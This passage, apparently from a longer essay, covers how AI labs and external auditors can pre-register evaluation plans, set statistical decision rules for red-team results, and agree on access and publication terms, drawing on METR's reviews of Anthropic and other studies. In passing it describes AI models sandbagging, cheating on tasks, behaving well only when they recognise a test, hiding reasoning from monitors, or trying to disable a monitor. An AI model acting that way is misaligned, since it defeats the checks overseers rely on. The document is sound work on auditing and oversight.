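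Psychologists did no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined studies that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 38 plans, they set aside 11 that were too hard to identify or lacked basic details such as the planned analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding data (12).

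Authors got the badge by declaring that a plan existed, and nobody reviewed the plan. Claesen and colleagues also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a researcher could appear to comply by promising very little. Checking was difficult even for specialists, and Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 judgments after hearing from the authors. Whoever compares a lab's or an auditor's report with the plan should hear from the report's authors before publishing a verdict.

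Neither study shows that researchers cheated. Many of the deviations in psychology were trivial, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the switched outcomes made treatments look better. But they cite a 2015 review of eight studies that did examine this. It found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, which is too often for carelessness alone to explain.

### Deviations that make a test better

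The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that researchers should sometimes depart from their plans. He holds that registration lets readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to show that a claim was wrong if it was wrong. Changing the analysis after seeing the data usually makes a test less severe, because the researcher could have picked whichever change saved the claim. But if a plan contains a mistake or rests on a false assumption, following it gives a less valid answer. Researchers have to weigh the loss of severity against the gain in validity, and show readers how they did so. Claesen and colleagues also write that sticking to a faulty plan would be bad statistical judgement.

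In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras studied whether a model's safety scores change when it works through a harness. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they turned out to ask for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular design. Gringras replaced them with real sycophancy questions, announced the change in an addendum, and kept the old set as a control.

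Data collection had already begun by then, but the change still looks sound because anyone could have spotted the mistake by reading the questions, without seeing any scores. If Gringras had followed the plan, the paper would have presented a measure of knowledge of AI as a measure of resistance to flattery.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) made a change that deserves more suspicion. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, they audited how scoring choices affect the ranking of language-processing systems and proposed a method that combines several scoring rules. After freezing their plan, they chose how close the method's performance had to be to that of the best single rule to count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.05, whether it passed depended on how they calculated the uncertainty. They settled on 0.10 because the method passed every time with that margin.

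Lu and colleagues disclose all this and label the choice exploratory, but they made it after seeing results, and the wider margin favours their own method. They then tested the method on data from another year and language pair, which is the best remedy for a deviation that might have been self-serving. The method passed at a margin of 0.10 and failed at 0.05.

A reader can judge a deviation by asking whether someone who hadn't seen the results would have had the same reason to make it, and whether it helps the side that made it. Nobody needs to settle whether a deviation was justified if the conclusion is the same without it. When van den Akker and colleagues compared registered and unregistered studies, they realised late on that they should leave out hypotheses predicting no effect. They published the results with and without those hypotheses, and found no difference between the two groups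 of studies in either case.

### What makes a plan binding

Registered reports come closest to binding researchers to their plans. The journal holds the plan, reviewers can compare the finished paper with it, and the promise of publication gives authors a reason to follow it. However, Claesen and colleagues cite a survey in which some accepted plans weren't available to readers.

In medicine, researchers pay a price for not registering, because many journals refuse to publish unregistered trials. They pay almost nothing for ignoring what they registered. The results are what one would expect: nearly everyone registers, and most papers contain silent changes. (The US drug regulator, which sometimes agrees on a protocol with a company beforehand, has more leverage because it can withhold approval.)

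A public plan is therefore necessary but has little effect alone. Someone other than the authors has to be paid for enough time to compare it properly with the report, and anyone who makes an undisclosed change must face consequences.

### How much of this AI evaluation has

Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" but gives no count. Other evidence supports the claim. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI journals and conferences don't require pre-registration, and that two workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions. PREP-Eval and STREAM ask for registration or give credit for it, but neither can penalise anyone. OpenAI kept its registered thresholds for gpt-oss private.

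The exceptions are recent, and the researchers checked their own compliance. Gringras registered hypotheses, scoring rules and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, then analysed 60,112 responses from six models. Two of the three harnesses lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, which was within the margin, while the third lowered them by 7.3. Registering the scoring method mattered because switching to a simple keyword search for refusals would have made four of five exploratory findings false, reversed or exaggerated.

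Gringras also publishes a table of nine departures from the plan, four of which have since been corrected. One of the five uncorrected departures was a configuration error that limited the length of responses. A more serious departure came in a follow-up experiment, whose separate registration called for new test questions. All 600 questions also appeared in the main study, and Gringras didn't run the registered statistical tests. Nobody else was responsible for finding these problems, but Gringras reports them and presents the follow-up as purely descriptive.

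Lu and colleagues went furthest in keeping records. They froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and logged the first change two minutes later. By the time they published in November, the log held 147 dated amendments, an average of at least two a day. They released it with their data and code. They also kept the predictions that failed, including one where they had expected a correlation of at least 0.7 and found −0.96, which they blame on a badly designed test.

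It would be unfair to fault Lu and colleagues for logging 147 changes, because a team that logged nothing would appear to have changed nothing. But a plan that changes twice a day restrains a team only if readers can tell which changes matter. At ten minutes each, checking all 147 would take about 24 hours. Lu and colleagues make this easier by providing one-line summaries and mentioning changes to a hypothesis where they discuss it. In an audit, the log could separate corrections that can't affect a score, such as fixing a misspelt file name, from changes that can.

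The date of the freeze also doesn't prove that all the data came after the plan. One of the three main comparisons used existing model outputs, and three training runs for another date from mid-September. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the freeze fixed the analysis but not the data. A registration should therefore record when each set of results was produced as well as when the parties signed the plan.

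Lu and colleagues were auditing benchmarks for tasks such as translation, and no product release depended on the answer. When a release is at stake, a lab and an auditor shouldn't expect either side to be this candid unprompted. They could pay a neutral third party for a few days' work to compare the final report with the plan and the computer logs, and agree that neither side may rely on a result obtained through an undisclosed change. Disclosed changes should carry no penalty, because otherwise both sides would have a reason to hide them or to write a plan too vague to break.

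## Deciding beforehand how results will be read

A lab and an auditor can follow a registered plan exactly and still disagree about what the result means. Suppose they run 530 attacks on a model's safeguards and nine get through. The lab reports that the safeguards stopped 98% of attacks, while the auditor reports nine ways to get past them. To avoid this argument, they need a decision rule, written before the test, that states what conclusion each possible result will lead to.

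### Turning a claim into a rule

Suppose the lab claims that at most 1% of the attacks in an agreed catalogue get past its safeguards, and both sides accept that 3% would be dangerous. The number of breaches depends partly on luck, so any rule will sometimes give the wrong verdict. It may fail safeguards that are as good as the lab says (a false alarm) or pass safeguards that are dangerous (a false pass). The two sides agree to tolerate a 5% chance of each, and write this rule:

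| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acceptable level | 1% of attacks get through |
| Dangerous level | 3% of attacks get through |
| Tolerated errors | 5% for a false alarm, 5% for a false pass |
| Sample | 530 independent attacks |
| Pass | 9 breaches or fewer |
| Grey zone | 10 to 12 breaches: run 530 new attacks, pass at 9 or fewer, no third try |
| Fail | 13 breaches or more |

The numbers come from the binomial formula. If each attack gets through with probability p, and no attack's success affects another's, the chance of exactly k breaches in n attacks is

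C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of n. Adding up the results for 0 to 9 breaches gives the chance of a pass. A spreadsheet can do this: BINOM.DIST(9, 530, 0.03, TRUE) returns 0.043, so dangerous safeguards have a 4.3% chance of passing. With 0.01 in place of 0.03 it returns 0.957, so safeguards at the acceptable level have a 4.3% chance of ten or more breaches. Drafters can find a suitable sample by trial and error. With 300 attacks and a pass mark of five, for example, the chance of a false alarm would be 8% and of a false pass 11%, so 300 is too few.

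The limit of nine breaches in 530 is a rate of 1.7%. It is higher than the 1% the lab claimed because safeguards with a true rate of 1% average 5.3 breaches and will often have a few more by chance. With this leeway, a pass doesn't show that the rate is 1% or less, though it rules out a rate of 3% with about 95% confidence. It would be wise for the agreement to include the exact sentence that the lab may publish after a pass.

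The grey zone prevents a single unlucky breach from failing good safeguards. This is how the whole rule performs:

| True breach rate | Pass at once | Second batch | Fail at once | Pass in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.7% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 34.9% | 26.7% | 51.8% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 80.4% | 5.0% |

The rule has to forbid a third try. If a lab with dangerously weak safeguards could keep running new batches until it passed, it would have about a 20% chance of passing within five batches.

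At a true rate of 2%, the two verdicts are about equally likely. The two sides accepted this when they chose their two levels, and an auditor who finds 2% alarming should say so then. Making 2% the dangerous level, with the same tolerated error rates, would take about 1,600 attacks.

The two error rates can also differ, since 5% is a convention and a false pass usually does more harm than a false alarm. Without a grey zone, lowering the pass mark from nine to seven would cut the chance of a false pass from 4.3% to 1.0% but raise the chance of a false alarm from 4.3% to 17%. That might be a good trade if a false alarm causes a two-week delay.

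### When the attacks resemble each other

These figures assume independent attacks, and real attack sets are rarely like that. Testers often write a few dozen basic attacks and then vary the wording, and if one version gets through, similar versions probably will too. Suppose the 530 attacks are really 53 families with ten variants each:

| Variants within a family | Chance of 10 or more breaches at a true rate of 1% | Chance of 9 or fewer at a true rate of 3% |
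|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 10% | 11% |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 41% | 20% |

The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the breach rate vary between families. Even a weak correlation more than doubles both errors.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between them. Here the divisor is 1.9, so the 530 attacks count as about 279 independent ones. Writing more variants helps little, because with 53 families and this correlation, even an unlimited number of variants would count as no more than 530 independent attacks. Testers should write new kinds of attack instead.

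An agreement has to define what counts as one attempt. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has made one attempt, not a hundred. Counting each prompt separately would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

Labs and auditors also need to agree in advance on what counts as a breach. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic counted four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. It did not count how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

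The two sides won't know the correlation before the test, but they can estimate it in a pilot and register a ceiling for it. If the correlation in the test data exceeds that ceiling, the result goes to the grey zone, however many breaches there were.

### What a clean result proves

Labs like to report that testers found no breaches. If 1% of attacks would succeed, the chance of seeing no breaches in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding none therefore rules out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out much lower rates. If the true rate were 0.5%, testers would find no breaches 22% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, they would find none 74% of the time.

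When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out, a shortcut Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article. It works because, if the true failure rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts would be about e⁻³, or 5%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure.

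Kaur's July 2026 paper examines more generally how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. It compares a system with a given harm rate to one with half that rate, and calculates how much a clean result shifts the odds towards the safer system.

| What the lab wants to claim from a clean result | Attempts needed at a harm rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
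| A system with this harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough to support every claim in the table about harms that occur 1% of the time, but only the weakest claim at 0.1% and none at 0.01%. Clean results are therefore useful evidence about common harms but almost worthless as evidence about the rare catastrophic ones, which are the main reason for auditing frontier models.

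Kaur also finds that with 520 prompts and a 1% harm rate, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from a single failure. Even a single failure favours the safer system, because a system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five.

The parties' choice of row in the table depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how likely they already think it is that the model is dangerous. Kaur's formula divides the harm of releasing a dangerous model by the harm of an unnecessary delay, then multiplies the result by the prior odds that the model is dangerous. This gives the required shift in the odds. If a bad release is 100 times worse than a delay and the auditor thinks the odds are even, the odds must shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 attempts at a 1% harm rate. A lab that puts the odds of danger at one to nine would need a shift of only 11, or 478 attempts. The two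 sides could therefore agree on all the statistics and still want tests of different sizes. They should use the more worried side's odds, since 437 extra prompts cost very little.

Besides running more prompts, auditors can get stronger evidence from attacks that succeed much more often on dangerous systems than on acceptable ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break into 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, one failed campaign by such a team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would instead break into 85% of acceptable systems, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. Readers therefore need more than an auditor's success rate, so the auditor should also run its attacks on a system that both sides know to be weak and on one that they consider acceptable. Kaur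 admits that the acceptable system is hard to find, because nobody can be sure that a system is acceptable.

None of this arithmetic covers attacks unlike those in the test, so the lab's published sentence should mention the catalogue.

### Three readings of one estimate

When a test produces an estimate with a range around it, the two sides have to agree on which part of the range to compare with the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, for example, requires progress at twice the old pace. There are three obvious rules:

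- **Central estimate:** the lab has crossed the threshold if the best estimate is at least 2.
- **Lower bound:** the lab has crossed it only if the whole range is at or above 2.
- **Upper bound:** the lab has crossed it unless the whole range is below 2.

Applied to METR's figures for October, as Bot Mutiny reports them, the rules give different verdicts:

| METR's figure | Central estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
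|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index: 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Overall judgment: about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | Crossed, just | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Index under other choices of analysis: 1.1 to 2.9 | No single figure | Not crossed | Crossed |

Choosing a rule has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the range stays proportional to the one around 1.9, the upper-bound rule takes effect when the central estimate reaches about 1.4, and the lower-bound rule takes effect when it reaches about 2.5.

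METR and Anthropic seem to have been using different rules. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the line, which is enough to count as a crossing under an upper-bound rule. Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", relied on a central estimate. Brinsa reports that this estimate was just below two, which does not count as a crossing under a central-estimate rule.

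At least as Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which of these rules applies. The word "plausibly" sets a low bar for attributing a doubling to AI, but the summary gives no standard for how sure anyone must be that the doubling happened.

An upper-bound rule seems best for an early warning, because a warning should leave time to act. It also gives the lab a reason to measure carefully, since a narrower range means fewer false alarms. Under a lower-bound rule, the lab benefits from poor measurement, because a wide enough range keeps the lower bound below the threshold. Labs can object that an upper-bound rule lets an auditor trigger the threshold by being very uncertain, so the agreement should also specify how to calculate the range.

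Statistical significance is a poor substitute for any of these rules. In Gringras's study of harnesses, the two drops of 0.8 percentage points were statistically significant but fell within the registered margin for no meaningful change. Without that margin, one side could have reported significant harm and the other a negligible effect, and both would have been correct.

### Running every reasonable analysis

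The range also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which models to include, how to score a refusal, and what to do with an answer the software can't read. A specification is one complete set of these choices. To draw a specification curve, the analyst runs every reasonable specification and plots the results from lowest to highest. If nearly all the results agree, it matters little who chose the main analysis.

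Gringras listed 29 of these choices before collecting data. The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but Gringras ran 18 in a main set and 384 in an exploratory one. The harness that had lowered safety by 7.3 points lowered it significantly in all 18 main specifications. The result was much less stable for another harness, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. This harness lowered safety slightly in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications. The exploratory set covered five models instead of six, which may explain part of the reversal. Someone with a stake in the result could still have found a defensible analysis to support the answer they wanted.

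The scoring method can also reverse a finding. In Gringras's study, the keyword search for refusals would have done so because it tends to mistake a model's long working notes for partial compliance. The format of the questions made a large difference too. Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions in two forms, and compared how often they resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Multiple choice, scored by software | Open-ended, scored by another model |
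|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.2 scores higher in one format and Opus in the other. If a lab had promised a score of at least 70%, whether Opus met the promise would have depended on the format.

Before an audit's test is run, the two sides can each contribute the same number of specifications to a list and mark one as the main analysis. They might agree that the claim stands if the main analysis and at least 90% of the others support it. If the main analysis supports it but fewer of the others do, the result falls in the grey zone. The 90% is not a probability, because all the analyses use the same data. Keeping the list short limits how far either side can pad it with near-copies of its favourite specification.

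Choosing how to analyze results after they are published is less convincing. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's progress using several selections of models. In one version, the scores jump at the Mythos model and then grow 1.63 times as fast as before. This is a useful check, but dprkay chose the selections after seeing the data and already expected both a jump and a moderate acceleration.

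Reanalysis changes some quantities more than others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, which treat the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then really be about 4 hours or 23. A threshold based on the doubling time would therefore be more robust than one based on hours, but it wouldn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

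### Combining several kinds of evidence

Most safety claims rest on more than one test, so an agreement should state how the results combine. The strictest rule, under which any single failure defeats the claim, produces many false alarms. Suppose the lab runs the 530-attack test on ten categories of harm, a category passes if at most nine attacks succeed, and the true success rate is 1% in each. The lab then has about a 36% chance of failing at least one category. The two sides can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by giving each failed category a second batch.

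Averaging the results avoids this, but it can hide a serious problem. On the sycophancy questions, one of Gringras's harnesses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a range from 0 to 0.88. Gringras therefore advises against using one combined score to decide on a release.

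A more principled method is to multiply the strengths of the evidence from each test. If one test shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 5, together they shift them by 50. But this works only if the tests can't fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could pass twenty of them because of a single decision to behave well when tested. Kaur notes that the twenty results together could then provide no more evidence about the model than that decision does. The parties can list the assumptions behind each test and count tests that share a doubtful assumption as one.

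Kaur acknowledges that how to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, interviews and studies of a model's inner workings, is still an open problem. But the parties can decide which evidence overrides which. For example, a confirmed incident in real use should outweigh any number of clean tests of the same behaviour. They can also decide how to treat missing data. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted an unanswered survey question as a "no". A better default is to count a missing answer against whichever side would benefit from leaving it out.

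Some thresholds also specify a cause, which a measurement of speed can't establish. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, nostalgebraist (2024) accepts that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025 but doubts that AI assistance was the reason. OpenAI's models had shown a similar jump in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit later. A lab and an auditor could agree in advance on what would distinguish the two explanations. A change in training method should raise the pace once, while help from steadily improving AI should keep raising it. The test is imperfect, because new ideas may get harder to find at the same time, but it would be better than arguing about the cause afterwards.

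### Who has to prove what

The lab and auditor need to agree on a default for results in the grey zone, because the lab will either release the model or hold it back while the uncertainty lasts. There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the lab, since it holds most of the evidence, it chooses the release date, and other people would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. In the invented audit, the lab would have to treat its safeguards as inadequate until the second batch was finished.

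Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go much further in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to make developers list every assumption behind their evaluations, justify each one to outside experts, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Developers would have to justify assuming, for example, that they have considered every route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

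Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions where the danger is human misuse, but they currently see no clear way to do so for systems that could cause harm on their own. Taken literally, their rule would halt frontier development now, before anyone had run a test. Some people would welcome that, but no lab is likely to sign a voluntary agreement that includes such a rule. The list of assumptions is still worth adopting, with a note beside each saying what happens to the claim if that assumption is false.

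An unlimited burden also gives the auditor too much power, because the auditor can always ask for one more test. The agreement should therefore cap the extra work, as the single second batch does, and state who pays for it.

The burden of proof should depend on the question. A lab that wants to release a model should have to show that the model meets the agreed standard, while an auditor who accuses a lab of breaking a promise should have to show that the lab broke it, since even a false accusation can damage the company.

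Final reports also need separate verdicts on whether the claim is probably true and whether the lab has shown it to be true. When METR reviewed the February report, it concluded that the claim was probably true but that the lab had not shown it, so the lab would have failed under a rule that gave it the burden of proof.

### Is the science ready for decision rules?

Cotra objected in September 2026 that labs' claims are too imprecise to verify. The objection rests on doubts about the science. In Cotra's view, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly accelerate. Cotra therefore wants investigators to publish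 as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the auditors.

This is a serious objection to much of what a drafter might write. The invented audit works because the two sides have a catalogue of attacks and can recognise a breach. They have no such catalogue for loss of control, where a pass mark of nine in 530 would suggest a precision that doesn't exist. A badly chosen rule could also do harm, because a lab could cite a pass as proof of safety.

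The best reply is that labs will judge whether the evidence is good enough each time they consider a release, even if the science isn't ready. Without a rule set beforehand, they do this after seeing the results and with the launch date in mind. Immature methods make this worse because they allow more defensible readings of the same data. METR's index could support any speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9, which gives a motivated reader plenty of choice. Gringras compares AI safety evaluation to psychology during its replication crisis, when many published findings failed to hold up. Psychologists took up registration without waiting for their methods to mature.

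Cotra's own verdict that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold shows that an imperfect rule can be useful. The policy's two conditions were loose, but anyone who disagreed could name the condition they thought Anthropic hadn't met. Cotra could fairly answer that the verdict depended on trusting METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see.

A rule can accommodate both sides of this argument if it ties an action to an observation and doesn't try to certify that a model is safe. For example, the lab and the auditor could agree that if the auditor confirms that a model tried to disable a monitor during internal use, the lab will suspend that use until they agree on a fix. They can apply this rule without a theory of loss of control. Such rules should expire after six months or with the next major model, so that an early guess doesn't become a permanent standard.

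The auditor should also reserve perhaps a third of its time for the open-ended investigation that Cotra recommends. If the auditor finds something alarming that no clause covers, the agreement should allow it to move a passing result into the grey zone.

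## Agreeing what the auditor may see and publish

A decision rule is no use if the lab won't let the auditor collect the evidence or publish it. Labs have reasons to keep some things secret, so they usually give auditors only partial access and keep some control over the final report. Both sides need to agree on these limits before testing starts, and on how to treat a claim when the evidence for it is missing.

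### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the auditor can do with the model, what the lab tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has. Drafters can easily overlook time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

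These are the kinds of access that a drafter will most often have to choose between:

| Access | Claims it can support | What the auditor should write if the lab refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get the released product to do | "We have no test results of our own for this model." |
| Model without safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | "A low score may reflect refusals, so it doesn't show what the model is unable to do." |
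| Reasoning traces | Whether there are signs that the model cheated, held back or recognised the test | "We can't tell whether the model underperformed on purpose." |
| Internal data | What models did inside the company, and how fast they are improving | "This finding relies on the lab's summary. We haven't seen the records." |
| Interviews | How to interpret the records, and where else to look | "We interpreted the data without help from the people who produced it." |
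| Staff-like access | That a thorough search found no evidence against the lab's claim | "We saw only what we asked for, and may not have known what to ask for." |

An auditor who has only the public interface can discover a danger only after the release. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the sample too small to prove much.

OpenAI has given some testers much more access. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested models both with and without safeguards, and several other groups read the models' reasoning. OpenAI says reading the reasoning helped testers spot sandbagging that the answers alone might not have revealed.

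Charnock and colleagues also describe deeper access to the model, such as reading its internal activity or training it further. Auditors with this access can attack the model more effectively, which gives a better idea of the worst case, but the access carries more risk for the lab. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can help someone work out its size and design. A lab can reduce the risk by letting auditors use these tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

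The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from simple queries with minimal information to full access to the model with comprehensive information. The levels are useful for comparing audits, but a contract should list the model access, the documents and the number of days separately. Otherwise a lab could provide excellent access to the model for only two days and still claim to have met a high level.

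Interviews are better at suggesting explanations than at settling which one is right. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both accounts come from Brinsa. An auditor who had heard only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

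Staff-like access matters most for claims that something never happened, because the auditor must be able to look in places nobody thought to list. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the access Anthropic began to provide in October. Six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, and they have company hardware and a place to work. Even with such access, an agreement should say whether the lab may refuse individual requests. Anthropic could refuse them during the autumn assessment, although METR still got more than it had expected.

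If the lab refuses a request, the auditor should report the refusal next to the conclusion it affects, with the date of the request and the lab's reason. Readers could easily miss it in an appendix. It also helps to separate evidence that readers can check from evidence they can't, as METR (2026) did in its March review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*.

### Written assurances

Some facts are easy for a lab to state but almost impossible for an outsider to discover, such as how the lab trained a model. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 depended on such facts. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning traces. The review exposed many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its traces, their absence would be very weak evidence for that conclusion.

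METR couldn't inspect the training, so it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the reasoning weren't misleading.

Written assurances made sense here because OpenAI knew the facts, so a false answer would have been a lie that any well-placed employee could expose. Assurances about matters of judgment are much weaker evidence, because a lab can sincerely write "we found no sign of sabotage" without having looked very hard.

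An assurance from the lab should be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. For example, "We did not penalise the model for anything it wrote in its reasoning" is better than "we trained the model responsibly". Someone who has checked the facts should sign the assurance, and the lab should have to correct it if the facts change. The auditor should publish the questions and answers, or at least state which conclusions depend on them. OpenAI's remark that it had pre-registered thresholds for gpt-oss would not have met this standard, because METR never learned what the thresholds were.

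The auditor can also check a few of the lab's assurances, chosen at random, against its records. Suppose the lab gives 12 assurances and the auditor picks three to check after the lab has signed them all. If one is false, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding it. If three are false, the chance of finding at least one is 62%. These odds aren't high, but they may be enough to make whoever signs more careful. The lab also has to open only a small part of its records.

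### Who controls the published text

Recent audits have differed widely in how much control they gave the lab. The table below includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It also includes OpenAI's terms for pre-release testers, taken from contract excerpts it published in 2025.

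| Engagement | What the lab could do | What the auditor could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Veto the review, or redact any part of it | METR disclosed both rights, and that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
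| *Frontier Risk Report* | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave without any announcement; it could not veto the report | METR noted a redaction only if it thought it highly relevant to the conclusions |
| Testing for OpenAI before a release | Approve or refuse any publication, in writing | The terms of the contract were themselves confidential |

Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the October review after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusion. They had started work before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they expected different terms in future.

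Still, a veto can mislead readers without anyone making a false statement. Suppose a lab commissions ten reviews and blocks the two harshest. Readers would see eight reviews, each with a truthful note that the lab had removed nothing. If a lab insists on a veto, the auditor should at least have the right to announce that the lab has used it.

The *Frontier Risk Report* has a similar problem. METR let any company withdraw unannounced, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so a company that disliked its report could have left at that point. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth dropped out. METR offered this option to protect its relationships with the companies, and may well have needed it to get four rivals to take part in a pilot. Next time, METR could name the participants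 at the start, or at least publish how many left.

In other ways the pilot gave METR more freedom than usual. The companies received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. But METR acknowledges that it held back. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. An auditor that needs to be invited back will always feel pressure to make such concessions, and rules agreed beforehand would leave fewer of them to its discretion.

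OpenAI's terms are the most restrictive of the four. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its published clause doesn't limit refusals to those grounds. The same clause makes the output of any unreleased version of a model confidential. Tests on versions without safeguards often give the most informative results, but those versions usually stay unreleased, so an auditor would need permission to publish the results even after the product is on sale. OpenAI does point to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after its review. The clause would be fairer if it listed the permitted grounds for refusal and treated silence after, say, ten working days as approval.

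The auditor should also be free to disclose its own ties to the lab. In November, METR disclosed that it had accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. It added that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work, as Bot Mutiny reports.

### What readers lost in November

METR saw extensive evidence when it assessed whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. METR's list of that evidence, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes data on different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

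Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still argue about the benchmark trend, but they can't check several things that matter more:

- **Algorithms.** METR saw estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. Cotra, who worked from the public version, had to infer a figure from assumptions.
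- **Bottlenecks.** Mowshowitz takes METR to have seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The analysis is missing, although this may be the most important claim in the report for anyone thinking about next year.
- **Forecasts.** Nobody outside can later compare what Anthropic expected with what happened, which would have been a good test of its judgment.
- **Disagreement.** The METR team was not unanimous, and readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence favours the majority or the dissenters.

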